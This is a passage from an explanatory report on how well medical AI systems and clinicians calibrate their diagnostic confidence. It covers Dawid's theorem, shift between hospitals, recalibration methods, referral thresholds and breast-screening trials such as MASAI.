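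The skin photographs from the first section allow a more direct comparison of confidence, because the dermatologists and the models rated their diagnoses on the same five-point scale. The models' confidence averaged 3.0 to 3.2 across all the diagnoses they listed, and the dermatologists' averaged 2.65. These averages depend partly on how many diagnoses each side listed, because both could list up to three per photograph and lower-ranked ones usually get lower ratings. The clearer difference is that the models' confidence in their first choice hardly varied, even on photographs that the dermatologists found hard.

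That doesn't prove that the dermatologists were well calibrated. Dolphin and Knowles plotted the models' confidence against how often a dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis, but didn't do the same for the dermatologists. On a harder subset of 78 cases, they found that one dermatologist's first choice appeared on at least one of the two colleagues' lists 58% of the time. With that much disagreement, modest confidence was sensible. But finding out whether each dermatologist was less confident on the particular cases he or she got wrong would take a biopsy or another independent test.

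### Differences between individual radiologists

An average can hide large differences between clinicians. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 possible findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. Martin counted a probability above 50% as "yes" and used the probability of the chosen answer as the radiologist's confidence. The reference standard was the average judgement of five experts.

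The radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% of the time with AI predictions to consult. A high success rate is easier to reach when findings are uncommon, as many of these 15 are, because someone who said "no" to such a finding on every X-ray would usually be right.

Martin measured miscalibration as the distance between each radiologist's average confidence and success rate. Among radiologists with similar success rates, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better, a typical difference between two radiologists, gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI. This difference is small, but it is almost as large as the average gain from AI. Well-calibrated radiologists may gain more because they are better at judging when to follow the AI and when to trust themselves.

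The result is tentative. It shows an association, not a cause, and it appears only when the analysis also accounts for success rate. Martin's measure can also understate miscalibration, because overconfidence on some findings cancels out underconfidence on others. ECE catches some of these opposite errors, and when Martin used it instead, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

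### Second opinions and shared mistakes

Both AI models and clinicians can be overconfident, though some of the models were underconfident. The practitioners in the survey overestimated the probability of disease more often than GPT-4 or o1-preview did. The models' more distinctive weakness is that they state nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. None of these studies used an independent reference standard to test clinicians for the same weakness.

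Equal calibration wouldn't make a model and a doctor equally safe, because doctors can act on their doubts. A doctor who isn't sure can order another test, look something up, call a specialist or ask the patient to come back tomorrow. Exam questions and written cases remove these options, so they may make a doctor's uncertainty look more harmful than it would be in a clinic. The difference between doctor and model depends partly on how a hospital sets up the system. MIRA, for example, can order tests too. For both, the safeguard works only when confidence is low enough to prompt a check. A doctor who is wrongly 95% sure of pneumonia has little reason to look for another explanation.

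Clinicians also differ from one another. If 30% of doctors would misdiagnose a certain patient, and their mistakes are unrelated, then two doctors will both be wrong only 9% of the time. Asking the same model again helps less than asking a second doctor. Han and colleagues found that taking the most common of 20 answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on the ultrasound cases from 49% to 55%, but it did not significantly change the other three models' rates, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. If many hospitals use the same model, they may all make the same mistake with similar patients.

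But different doctors sometimes make the same mistake. When Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners the numerical question about the rare disease, at least three-quarters answered 95% or more, although the right answer was 2%. A patient who took that positive result to a second doctor would probably have heard the same wrong answer.

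## Why a system cannot be certain that its own probabilities are right

A hospital can measure a system's calibration on past cases, but the next patients may be different. A system can allow for this by lowering its stated confidence. But the lower figure does not show the chance that many answers will be wrong together, and it depends on the same assumptions as the answers.

### Doubt about one's own estimate

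Suppose a developer installs a diagnostic system in a hospital where nobody has tested it. The system attaches a probability of 90% to the possibility that its model fits the patients there, in which case it will be right on 90% of cases. Otherwise it expects to be right on 60%. Its best single figure is:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

For one patient, 87% is a sensible answer, and no other figure has a better expected Brier score. However, it can mislead someone planning for 1,000 patients. They would expect about 130 errors, and if the errors were unrelated, the total would almost always fall between 109 and 151. But this hospital will see about 100 errors if the model fits and about 400 if it doesn't, so a total near 130 is very unlikely.

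The errors are related because they share a cause. Before any answers are marked, the chance of an error on a given case is 13%. After one error, the chance of an error on the next case rises to 19%, because the first error is a sign that the model fits poorly. If four of the first ten answers are wrong, the probability of a poor fit rises from 10% to 71%. The system can make this correction only if somebody tells it which answers were wrong.

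Averaging over hospitals also hides the problem. If the developer installs the system in 100 hospitals and the model fits 90 of them, about 87% of all the answers will be right. If the system states 87% confidence, it will look perfectly calibrated overall, although its confidence is 3 points too low in the 90 hospitals it fits and 27 points too high in the other ten.

The system could report both possible success rates, 90% and 60%, instead of their average. That would be more informative, but the 90% chance of a good fit is also an estimate, and the system still assumes that no other success rate is possible. A scanner that labels left as right might reduce the success rate to 30%, which the system's calculation doesn't allow for.

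### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, worked out what forecasters must believe about their own calibration. His forecaster states a probability of rain every evening, knowing the weather on all previous days. The forecaster is coherent, meaning his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody could sell him a set of bets that is certain to lose.

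To test him, someone picks out certain days, such as those with a forecast close to 30%. The rule for picking days can use anything known the evening before, but not the next day's weather. After *k* days, p(k) is the share of the chosen days on which it rained, and π(k) is the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the rule goes on choosing days for ever, then:

p(k) − π(k) → 0, with probability 1

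The probability in this result is the forecaster's own. Each forecast is what he expects on average for the next day, given everything he has seen. By his reckoning, the differences between forecasts and results therefore average zero and cancel out over a long run.

A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must believe that they are well calibrated, even when the evidence is against him. Suppose he names a temperature each evening that he thinks the next day is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80 of the next 100 days exceed it. By his own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that he is bad at forecasting, but he must put the result down to an extraordinary coincidence, because his forecasts already took account of every earlier result.

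The theorem concerns what the forecaster believes, and that belief can be badly wrong. If the system in the hospital learned the outcome of every case, its confidence would move from 87% towards either 90% or 60%, the only two success rates it considers possible. It would end up calibrated if one of those was the true rate. If the true rate was 30%, its confidence would move to 60%, the closer of the two, and stay there. The system would then be overconfident by 30 points and still certain that it would become calibrated.

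The theorem shows only that a forecaster who reasons coherently from a fixed set of assumptions, and receives feedback, will never come to doubt his long-run calibration. Many medical AI systems never learn what happened to their patients, and without that feedback even a coherent system can foresee its own miscalibration. The one in the example would state 87% on every case while being sure that the true rate was either 90% or 60%. Dawid reports an earlier argument by Harrison that, without feedback, people who doubt their own calibration can never treat two of their judgements as unrelated. Language models differ even more from Dawid's forecaster, because nothing forces their probabilities to be coherent, and they can easily produce the sentence "I may be miscalibrated".

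Dawid found his own result disturbing because it gives zero probability to miscalibration, which happens all the time. He thought that a sensible person should never give zero probability to something that could really happen. He also pointed out that a forecaster who sees rain on only 20% of his "30%" days cannot coherently change his next "30%" to 20%, since the 30% was already supposed to take those earlier days into account. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, was less troubled. He wrote that coherence is a weak requirement, met even by someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. He added that no real person could say in advance how every possible future discovery would change their forecasts, as Dawid's forecaster must.

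### Why no fixed method works on every sequence

Dawid doubted that any coherent method could be immune to miscalibration but left the question open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. He imagined a case in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. On days with a given forecast, the long-run rate of rain then does not match the forecast.

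Dawid's reply to Oakes contains a simpler example, which *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) retells with snow. An imaginary opponent called Nature reads each forecast and makes it snow if the stated probability of snow is below 50%, but not otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. No method that always gives the same forecast from the same record can avoid this.

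A system's stated probability can change the outcome it predicts, because hospital staff act on it. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes this problem for events controlled by someone who sees the forecast first. Suppose that 80% of a group of patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, without early antibiotics, and 40% would with them. The staff treat everyone whose stated risk is 50% or more. If the system states 80%, they treat the patients and 40% develop sepsis. If the developer then corrects the figure to 40%, the staff stop treating and 80% develop sepsis. No single number is calibrated, and the correction harms patients. The developer can avoid this by specifying what the number refers to, such as the risk without treatment, although it is then harder to check.

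This problem affects predictions more than diagnoses, because a patient who already has a tumour has it whatever probability the system states. Oakes proved that no fixed method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, but a method that fails on some sequences can still do well on all the patients it ever assesses.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who picks his forecasts partly at random can get as close to perfect calibration as he likes, whatever sequence Nature chooses. Their later paper, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011), gives a short proof. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, he could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point and be almost perfectly calibrated. He therefore has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's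 gain is the other's loss, then implies that he has one randomised strategy that works against all of Nature's strategies, even if he knows nothing about the weather.

Passing a calibration test therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the subject. Foster and Vohra also describe a broader result by Sandroni. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and a fully informed forecaster would very probably pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability by randomising its forecasts.

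Cheating this way is harder in a medical study, because the randomising forecaster needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast, and most studies reveal no answers until the end. The cruder method from the first section still works, because a system that knows its average success rate can attach that figure to every answer. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that expertise should be judged by the Brier score rather than calibration.

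### Is it rational to be so sure?

Belot sharpened Dawid's worry. He proved that for any forecasting method, the sequences on which it is calibrated are "meagre", a topologist's term for a negligibly small set. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns to extend a record of snowy and snowless days, adding as many days as they like. One wants the method to end up calibrated and the other wants it to fail. The second player can always win, by adding a long enough run of days on which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Yet every coherent forecaster of Dawid's kind attaches a probability of 1 to being calibrated. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argues that a theory of rationality shouldn't require this sort of arrogance. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

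Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's standard of modesty defeats itself. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half are also meagre, so the standard, as they understand it, would make someone immodest for expecting a fair coin to come up heads about half the time. A stricter version would require people to be certain that the share of heads will swing for ever between almost 0% and almost 100%. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that this reply attacks conditions Belot never endorsed and that a better version of his argument survives.

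The theorems about convergence assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Elga (2015) argues in *Bayesian humility* that people who don't accept this rule as a requirement of rationality are free to doubt that their opinions will converge on the truth. Dawid also assumed the rule, but he believed that his general conclusion didn't depend on it.

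The dispute is about infinite sequences, and Belot sees no special problem in it for practical statisticians. A hospital that has marked 2,000 answers can't tell whether the full sequence would have belonged to the meagre set. Dawid's theorem is more directly useful, because it implies that a well-calibrated forecaster and a hopeless one can be equally certain that they will turn out to be calibrated.

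### From a group to one patient

Calibration describes groups of patients, but each patient wants to know about their own case. Suppose doctors follow 400 patients and compare two simple systems, one that uses only age and one that uses only smoking.

| Patients | Number | Fell ill | Risk from age | Risk from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | 100 | 40 | 30% | 30% |
| Older non-smokers | 100 | 20 | 30% | 10% |
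| Younger smokers | 100 | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Younger non-smokers | 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 patients to whom the age system gave a 30% risk, 60 fell ill, and the same is true of the smoking system. But the age system gave older non-smokers a 30% risk, while the smoking system gave them 10%.

Every person belongs to many groups with different rates of disease, so a patient's estimated risk depends on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews evidence that different clinical tools can be valid for a population and still give the same patient very different risks.

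Data can settle part of the disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that although nobody can measure one person's probability, the average outcome in a large enough group is measurable, and a model that gets this average wrong must be wrong about some people in the group. Among the older non-smokers, 20% fell ill, so both systems are off by 10 percentage points. A system that used age and smoking together would give the right figure for all four groups. Adding kidney disease would split each group again and change the figures, and after enough splits each patient would be in a group of one.

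*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't a real problem, because users can choose a method that promises calibration on the groups they care about. That is reasonable for a screening programme that has to plan by age group, but less helpful to the older non-smoker, who still has to decide which group matters. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) adds that anyone who knew the right group for every patient could look up that group's rate of disease, and wouldn't need calibration to guard against misleading scores.

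A system could instead give each patient a range, such as 20% to 40%, that contains the true probability 95% of the time. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that such ranges cannot be made arbitrarily narrow without assumptions about the data.

Suppose that 30% of patients fall ill and that no two patients have identical records. Every patient might have a 30% risk, or 30% of them might be certain to fall ill and the rest certain not to, in a pattern too intricate to show up in the records. The data would look the same either way. In the second case, every patient's true probability is 0% or 100%, so a range of 20% to 40% is wrong for everyone. To contain the true probability 95% of the time, the range would have to run from 0% to 100% for at least five patients in six.

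Doctors usually assume that similar patients have similar risks, which makes it possible to estimate a patient's risk within a narrow range. This is usually reasonable, but a system can't establish it from its own output. The assumption fails when a patient differs in an important way that the record leaves out.

### When the patients change

Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a place where the disease is rarer. Suppose a pattern on a scan appears in 16% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it. A developer calibrates a system at a specialist clinic and then sells it to a screening centre. The clinic and the centre each see 10,000 patients.

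| | Specialist clinic (20% ill) | Screening centre (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with the pattern | 320 of 2,000 | 32 of 200 |
| Healthy patients with the pattern | 80 of 8,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Share with the pattern who are ill | 80% | 25% |

At the clinic, the system correctly gives an 80% probability of illness when it finds the pattern. At the screening centre it still gives 80%, but only 25% of patients with the pattern are ill. The software hasn't changed, and it separates ill from healthy people as well as before.

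Someone who knows how common the disease is in both places can correct the figure using odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new place / odds of disease in the old place)

The old odds are 4 (80% against 20%). The odds of having the disease are 0.25 at the clinic and about 0.0204 at the screening centre, so the new odds are 4 × 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.33, or a probability of about 25%.

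The correction works only if the disease looks the same in both places. Screening tends to find disease earlier, and if early disease produces the pattern in 8% of ill people instead of 16%, the right figure is 14%. The right figure is also 14% if other conditions at the centre produce the pattern in 2% of healthy people instead of 1%.

A well-known failure involved the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its discrimination was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. A different rate of sepsis would not by itself have lowered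 the discrimination score, so there must have been some other difference that the formula above couldn't have corrected, such as the kinds of patients, the definition of sepsis or how staff kept records.

The eye system that Sheng and colleagues described in 2026 was much less well calibrated on photographs from a different collection. They could measure this because experts had already graded those photographs, but a clinic has no such grades for its new patients.

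### Repairs and what they assume

*Temperature scaling* is one of the simplest ways to correct miscalibrated probabilities. For a yes-or-no answer, developers convert the stated probability to log odds, divide by a number called the temperature, and convert the result back to a probability. They choose the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of cases whose correct answers are known. A temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%.

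The method assumes that new cases resemble the marked ones and that the system is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. It also leaves the order of the cases unchanged. With a temperature of about 2.1, System C from the first section would state 90% on every case instead of 99%, which makes it calibrated but no better at identifying its errors. No temperature could correct the system at the screening centre, where 80% should become 25%, because dividing log odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%.

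More flexible methods take the correction from a calibration curve, so that if 70% of the answers stated at 80% were right, 80% becomes 70%. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on this practice. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities of several possible diagnoses may no longer add up to 100%. If a curve turns 50% into 40%, 30% into 25% and 20% into 18%, the total is 83%. A developer can rescale the probabilities, but they then no longer match the curve.

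*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of correcting the probability. Suppose a developer has 99 cases with known diagnoses and wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The developer sorts the cases by the probability the system gave to the correct diagnosis, from highest to lowest. If the 90th probability is 15%, the system will list every diagnosis to which it gives at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot in the lung, it lists pneumonia and heart failure.

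The method's 90% holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, although the lists may then be too long to be useful. It depends on exchangeability, which means that the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99, and this may not be true of a patient from another hospital. The 90% is also an average, so a system whose lists contain the right diagnosis for 98% of common cases and 58% of unusual ones would meet the target if one case in five was unusual. In 2021, Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the 90% for every kind of patient and still give useful answers.

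*Calibration within subgroups* partly addresses this by checking and correcting the probabilities separately for groups such as women over 70 or people with diabetes. It requires the developer to have thought of the groups that matter, records that show who belongs to them, and enough labelled cases in each. Even then, it doesn't determine the probability for one person. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) explains that, with limited data, several models can be calibrated on all the chosen groups and be about equally accurate, yet disagree about individuals.

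*Drift detection* means watching for changes after a system enters use. The simplest version monitors only the system's inputs and outputs, on the assumption that any harmful change will show up there. At the screening centre it would have detected a change, because the pattern appeared in 130 of 10,000 patients instead of 400. But it couldn't have shown how to correct the probability. The pattern would also appear in 130 patients (50 ill and 80 healthy) if 20% of the patients were still ill but a new scanner revealed it in only 2.5% of those who were ill. The right probability would then be 38% instead of 25%.

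To tell these situations apart, the centre has to find out who is really ill, which takes time and, when errors are rare, many patients. This is even harder if only people with a positive result have further tests, because the centre then learns about its false alarms but not the cases it missed.

### Whether confidence can vouch for itself

All these repairs need marked cases or an assumption that the system can't check on its own. Asking the system whether its confidence is reliable would help only if reliable systems gave a different answer from unreliable ones. If 95% of well-calibrated systems and 95% of badly calibrated ones would answer yes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a yes is no evidence that the system is well calibrated. Dawid's theorem describes an extreme case, in which every coherent forecaster with feedback would answer yes.

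Some signals can still help identify when a system's confidence may be wrong. One is disagreement between repeated runs on the same case, as Han and colleagues found with some of the models they tested on ultrasound cases. A developer could also train a second program to predict when the first one's confidence is wrong. But we would have to judge either signal by its record on cases where someone had checked the answers, and that record is again evidence about past patients.

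Doctors can't confirm by introspection that their own judgement is right either, and Dawid's theorem was originally about human forecasters. Most of the practitioners in the survey by Morgan and colleagues gave 95% for a probability of 2%, and asking them whether they were sure would not have exposed the mistake.

Doctors can't certify their own reliability any more than machines can, but this doesn't show that a system needs no outside evidence, because patients don't rely on doctors' confidence alone. Doctors pass exams, train under supervision and work with colleagues who see some of their mistakes. These checks are far from perfect. Few doctors have ever had their calibration measured, so anyone who demands a calibration record from a system should admit that the same demand would disqualify most of the profession.

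Suppose instead that 100 doctors each see ten of the 1,000 patients, and that each doctor independently has a 90% chance of being right on 90% of cases and a 10% chance of being right on only 60%. The expected number of errors is again 130, but the total will nearly always be between about 100 and 160, because usually about ten of the doctors will be the less accurate ones. With a single system, there is a one in ten chance of about 400 errors. Doctors who share a textbook or a teacher also share some mistakes, so their real total would vary more than this, but still less than that of a single system making every diagnosis.

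A system also has an advantage over a doctor, because a hospital can run the same version on thousands of old cases before the system treats anyone.

Dawid mentioned computer diagnosis in his 1982 paper but wasn't worried about it, because he thought people would use such a system only tentatively and would change or discard it once its predictions clearly conflicted with reality. That safeguard depends on somebody noticing the conflict. A clinician who reviews each case will find disagreements with the system during ordinary work, but if the system acts alone, the hospital has to look for its mistakes deliberately.

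## How confidence decides whether the system acts or refers the case

A hospital that lets a system act on its confident answers and refers the other cases to a clinician has to set a threshold for the stated confidence. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong action does, how much a referral costs and how often the clinician would also be wrong.

### The referral threshold

The calculation needs four quantities:

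- *e* is the chance that the system's answer is wrong. If the system is well calibrated, this is 1 minus its stated confidence.
- *L* is the cost of acting on a wrong answer.
- *c* is the cost of a referral, such as the clinician's time and the patient's wait.
- *h* is the share of referred cases on which the clinician makes a mistake.

If the system acts, the expected cost is *eL*. If it refers the case, the cost is *c* plus *hL*, assuming that a clinician's mistake does as much harm as the system's. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

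eL < c + hL

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

e < c/L + h

The idea, which engineers call the reject option, is older than modern AI. Tang and Chen cite a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

If a wrong action is as bad as 20 referrals (*L* = 20 and *c* = 1) and clinicians never make mistakes (*h* = 0), the system should act only when its chance of error is below 5% (1/20), which means a stated confidence above 95%. The three imaginary systems from the first section, each right on 90 of 100 cases, would then have very different total losses.

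| | Cases it acts on | Cases referred | Wrong actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| System A (90% on every case) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| System B (99% on 80 cases, 55% on 20) | 80 | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| System C (99% on every case) | 100 | 0 | 10 | 200 |

System C has the same success rate as System B, but it costs twice as much as having no system because it is overconfident. If it stated 90% confidence, it would refer every case and cost 100, like System A. Underconfidence is wasteful too. If System B stated 94% on its 80 easy cases, it would refer all 100 cases, and the hospital would gain nothing from it.

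Miscalibration changes the outcome only when it moves a case across the threshold for acting, and when the stakes are high, a small miscalibration can do this. If a wrong action is as bad as 90 referrals, the system may act when its chance of error is below 1.1%. System B states 99% confidence on its 80 easy cases, an implied error rate of 1%, so it acts on them. Its actual error rate is 1.25% (one in 80). The one mistake and the 20 referrals are together as bad as 110 referrals, 10 more than with no system.

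Clinicians do make mistakes, which changes the comparison. The next table uses *L* = 20 again and assumes clinicians are equally likely to be wrong on every case.

| | Clinicians never wrong | Wrong on 5% | Wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| System A | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| System B | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| System C | 200 | 200 | 200 |

When clinicians are wrong on 10% of cases, System C is better than no system, because it results in the same number of mistakes and 100 fewer referrals. It still costs 120 more than System B because it is overconfident. The argument against System C therefore depends on how often the clinicians are wrong, and a hospital that has never measured *h* can't tell which column applies to it.

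One value of *L* is rarely enough, because a missed disease and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Suppose that clearing a patient who has cancer does 100 units of harm, sending a healthy patient for a biopsy does 4, a referral still does 1, and clinicians are never wrong. The system then needs more than 99% confidence to clear a patient and more than 75% to order a biopsy. The hospital has to judge the size of these harms before it can set either threshold.

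### Accuracy against coverage

A hospital that hasn't decided how to weigh errors against referrals can still compare confidence thresholds. Researchers sort a set of cases with known answers by the system's stated confidence, then calculate its success rate on the 10% with the highest confidence, the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. Plotting these rates against coverage, the share of cases the system keeps, shows how much more accurate the system is on those cases when the hospital refers more.

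For System B, the curve stays at 98.75% up to 80% coverage, then falls to 90% at full coverage. For Systems A and C, it stays at 90% throughout. The language models that Dolphin and Knowles tested on skin photographs would also have produced a fairly flat curve, because their confidence had little relation to which cases dermatologists found difficult.

*MedJev* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper rise in accuracy with confidence. The system analyses medical images and gives a probability to each of two to seven possible answers. It was right on 62.3% of 36,286 test questions, and on 92.7% of the 14.4% of questions where it was most confident. Its expected calibration error was about 0.06.

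MedJev made roughly 380 mistakes on the 14.4% of questions where it was most confident, which is about 5,200 questions. It was right on about 57% of the remaining 31,000, so most of the questions it would have referred for low confidence were ones it answered correctly. With the costs in the first example, even the confident group would not qualify as a whole, because its 7.3% error rate exceeds the 5% limit. If clinicians were wrong on 5% of the same questions, the limit would rise to 10% and the group would qualify.

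The test conditions were very different from those in a clinic. About 92% of the questions were about figures in published papers, and MedJev had trained on other examples from the same four collections. The curve also combines easy and hard tasks. MedJev was right on 94% of the chest X-rays, where it only had to choose between pneumonia and normal, and on 52% of the cases with several images and five possible diagnoses. The curve would rise even if MedJev's confidence were simply higher on the easier tasks. A clinic that does only one of those tasks needs the confidence to distinguish the patients MedJev is likely to diagnose correctly from those it is likely to get wrong.

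A curve of plain accuracy can be too simple because it counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as one error each. On skin images, for example, MedJev recognised 146 of 171 melanomas but labelled about a quarter of 909 ordinary moles as melanoma.

Some papers plot the error rate instead of the success rate and report the area under that curve, where lower is better. System B scores about 0.02, and Systems A and C score 0.10. Tang and Chen report an area of 0.013 on chest X-ray findings for the version of their model that gives probabilities and 0.247 for the version that writes text. But a system can get a low area just by making few errors. A system that was right on 99% of cases and stated the same confidence every time would score 0.01, but its confidence wouldn't help a hospital choose which cases to refer.

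Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful curve. *Just how sure are you?* compares several ways of getting small medical models to state their confidence when they answer questions about images. SteerConf, an existing method, prompts the model for its confidence several times, with instructions to be more or less cautious, and combines the answers. The paper's new method trains the model on normal images and on black ones, so that its confidence falls when the image no longer helps it find the answer. The table gives the results for one model, MedGemma, on three sets of questions.

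| Question set | Method | Success rate | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | SteerConf | 70% | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| | New method | 81% | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | SteerConf | 46% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| | New method | 46% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | SteerConf | 24% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| | New method | 23% | 0.18 | 0.51 |

On OmniMedVQA, SteerConf is better calibrated because its confidence stays close to the average success rate. A hospital with marked cases would still do better with the new method, which places far more of the errors at the bottom of its confidence ranking.

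That advantage mostly disappears on the other two sets. The new method was trained on OmniMedVQA, and its discrimination fell from 0.93 there to 0.64 on PMC-VQA and to chance on MedXpertQA. None of the methods the paper compares could separate right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, so the curve would be nearly flat and the only safe policy would be to refer every case.

### Learning when to refer

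Researchers have been testing referral by confidence in breast screening for several years. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that handles mammograms automatically when its certainty is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. A second part of the system looks for cancers after the radiologist's reading, to keep sensitivity high. The researchers, several of whom worked at Vara, a company in Berlin, tested the design on past cases.

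A fixed threshold on the system's confidence ignores how well clinicians do on the same cases. The referral rule can also be written as a comparison between the two, so that the system refers a case when:

e − h > c/L

If a case is equally hard for the system and the clinician, referring it takes time without preventing errors. A developer with records of past answers from both the system and clinicians can estimate the difference in their error rates for each range of the system's confidence scores. In this invented example, a wrong action is again as bad as 20 referrals, so a referral is worthwhile when the clinicians' error rate is at least 5 percentage points lower than the system's.

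| System's score for cancer | System wrong | Clinicians wrong | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 2% | 3% | −1 point | Act |
| 0.2–0.5 | 30% | 12% | 18 points | Refer |
| 0.5–0.8 | 35% | 33% | 2 points | Act |
| 0.8–1 | 6% | 8% | −2 points | Act |

In the third row, the system is wrong on more than a third of cases, but clinicians are hardly any better, which the system's confidence alone wouldn't show. The hospital should therefore look for another test instead of another opinion. This approach doesn't need calibrated scores, because the developer takes the error rates from the records.

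CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns when to rely on an AI model's opinion and when to defer to clinicians. In a comparison with a British breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each mammogram and a further reading settles disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind describes the setting as hypothetical. Such studies combine answers the model and the clinicians gave separately, so they can't show how clinicians would behave if they knew the system had referred a case to them.

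### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, used an AI risk score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

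*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their rate is a good test of a referral rule because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed in both groups, whatever score the program gave.

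The table also includes the size of each group, from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
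| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result narrowly passed. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and an 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers in every 10,000 women. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

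The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the cancers found at screening. The AI group had about 75 more of those and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have stayed hidden until the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

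AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If every mammogram had needed only one reading, the reduction would have been 50%, so roughly one in eight must have gone to two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had already found no sign of lower detection, with 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group.

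At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test autonomy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 1.7 of the program, which MASAI used, gave the highest score, 10, to 87% of the cancers that screening had found in past mammograms. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, screening would have missed the other 13%. A hospital could miss fewer cancers by leaving only the mammograms with the very lowest scores unread, but it would also save less work.

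The newer version, 2.1, gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of those cancers. That is an improvement, but it also means a score of 9 implies a different risk after the update. A hospital that sets its threshold using one version has to check it again with the next.

### What happens after referral

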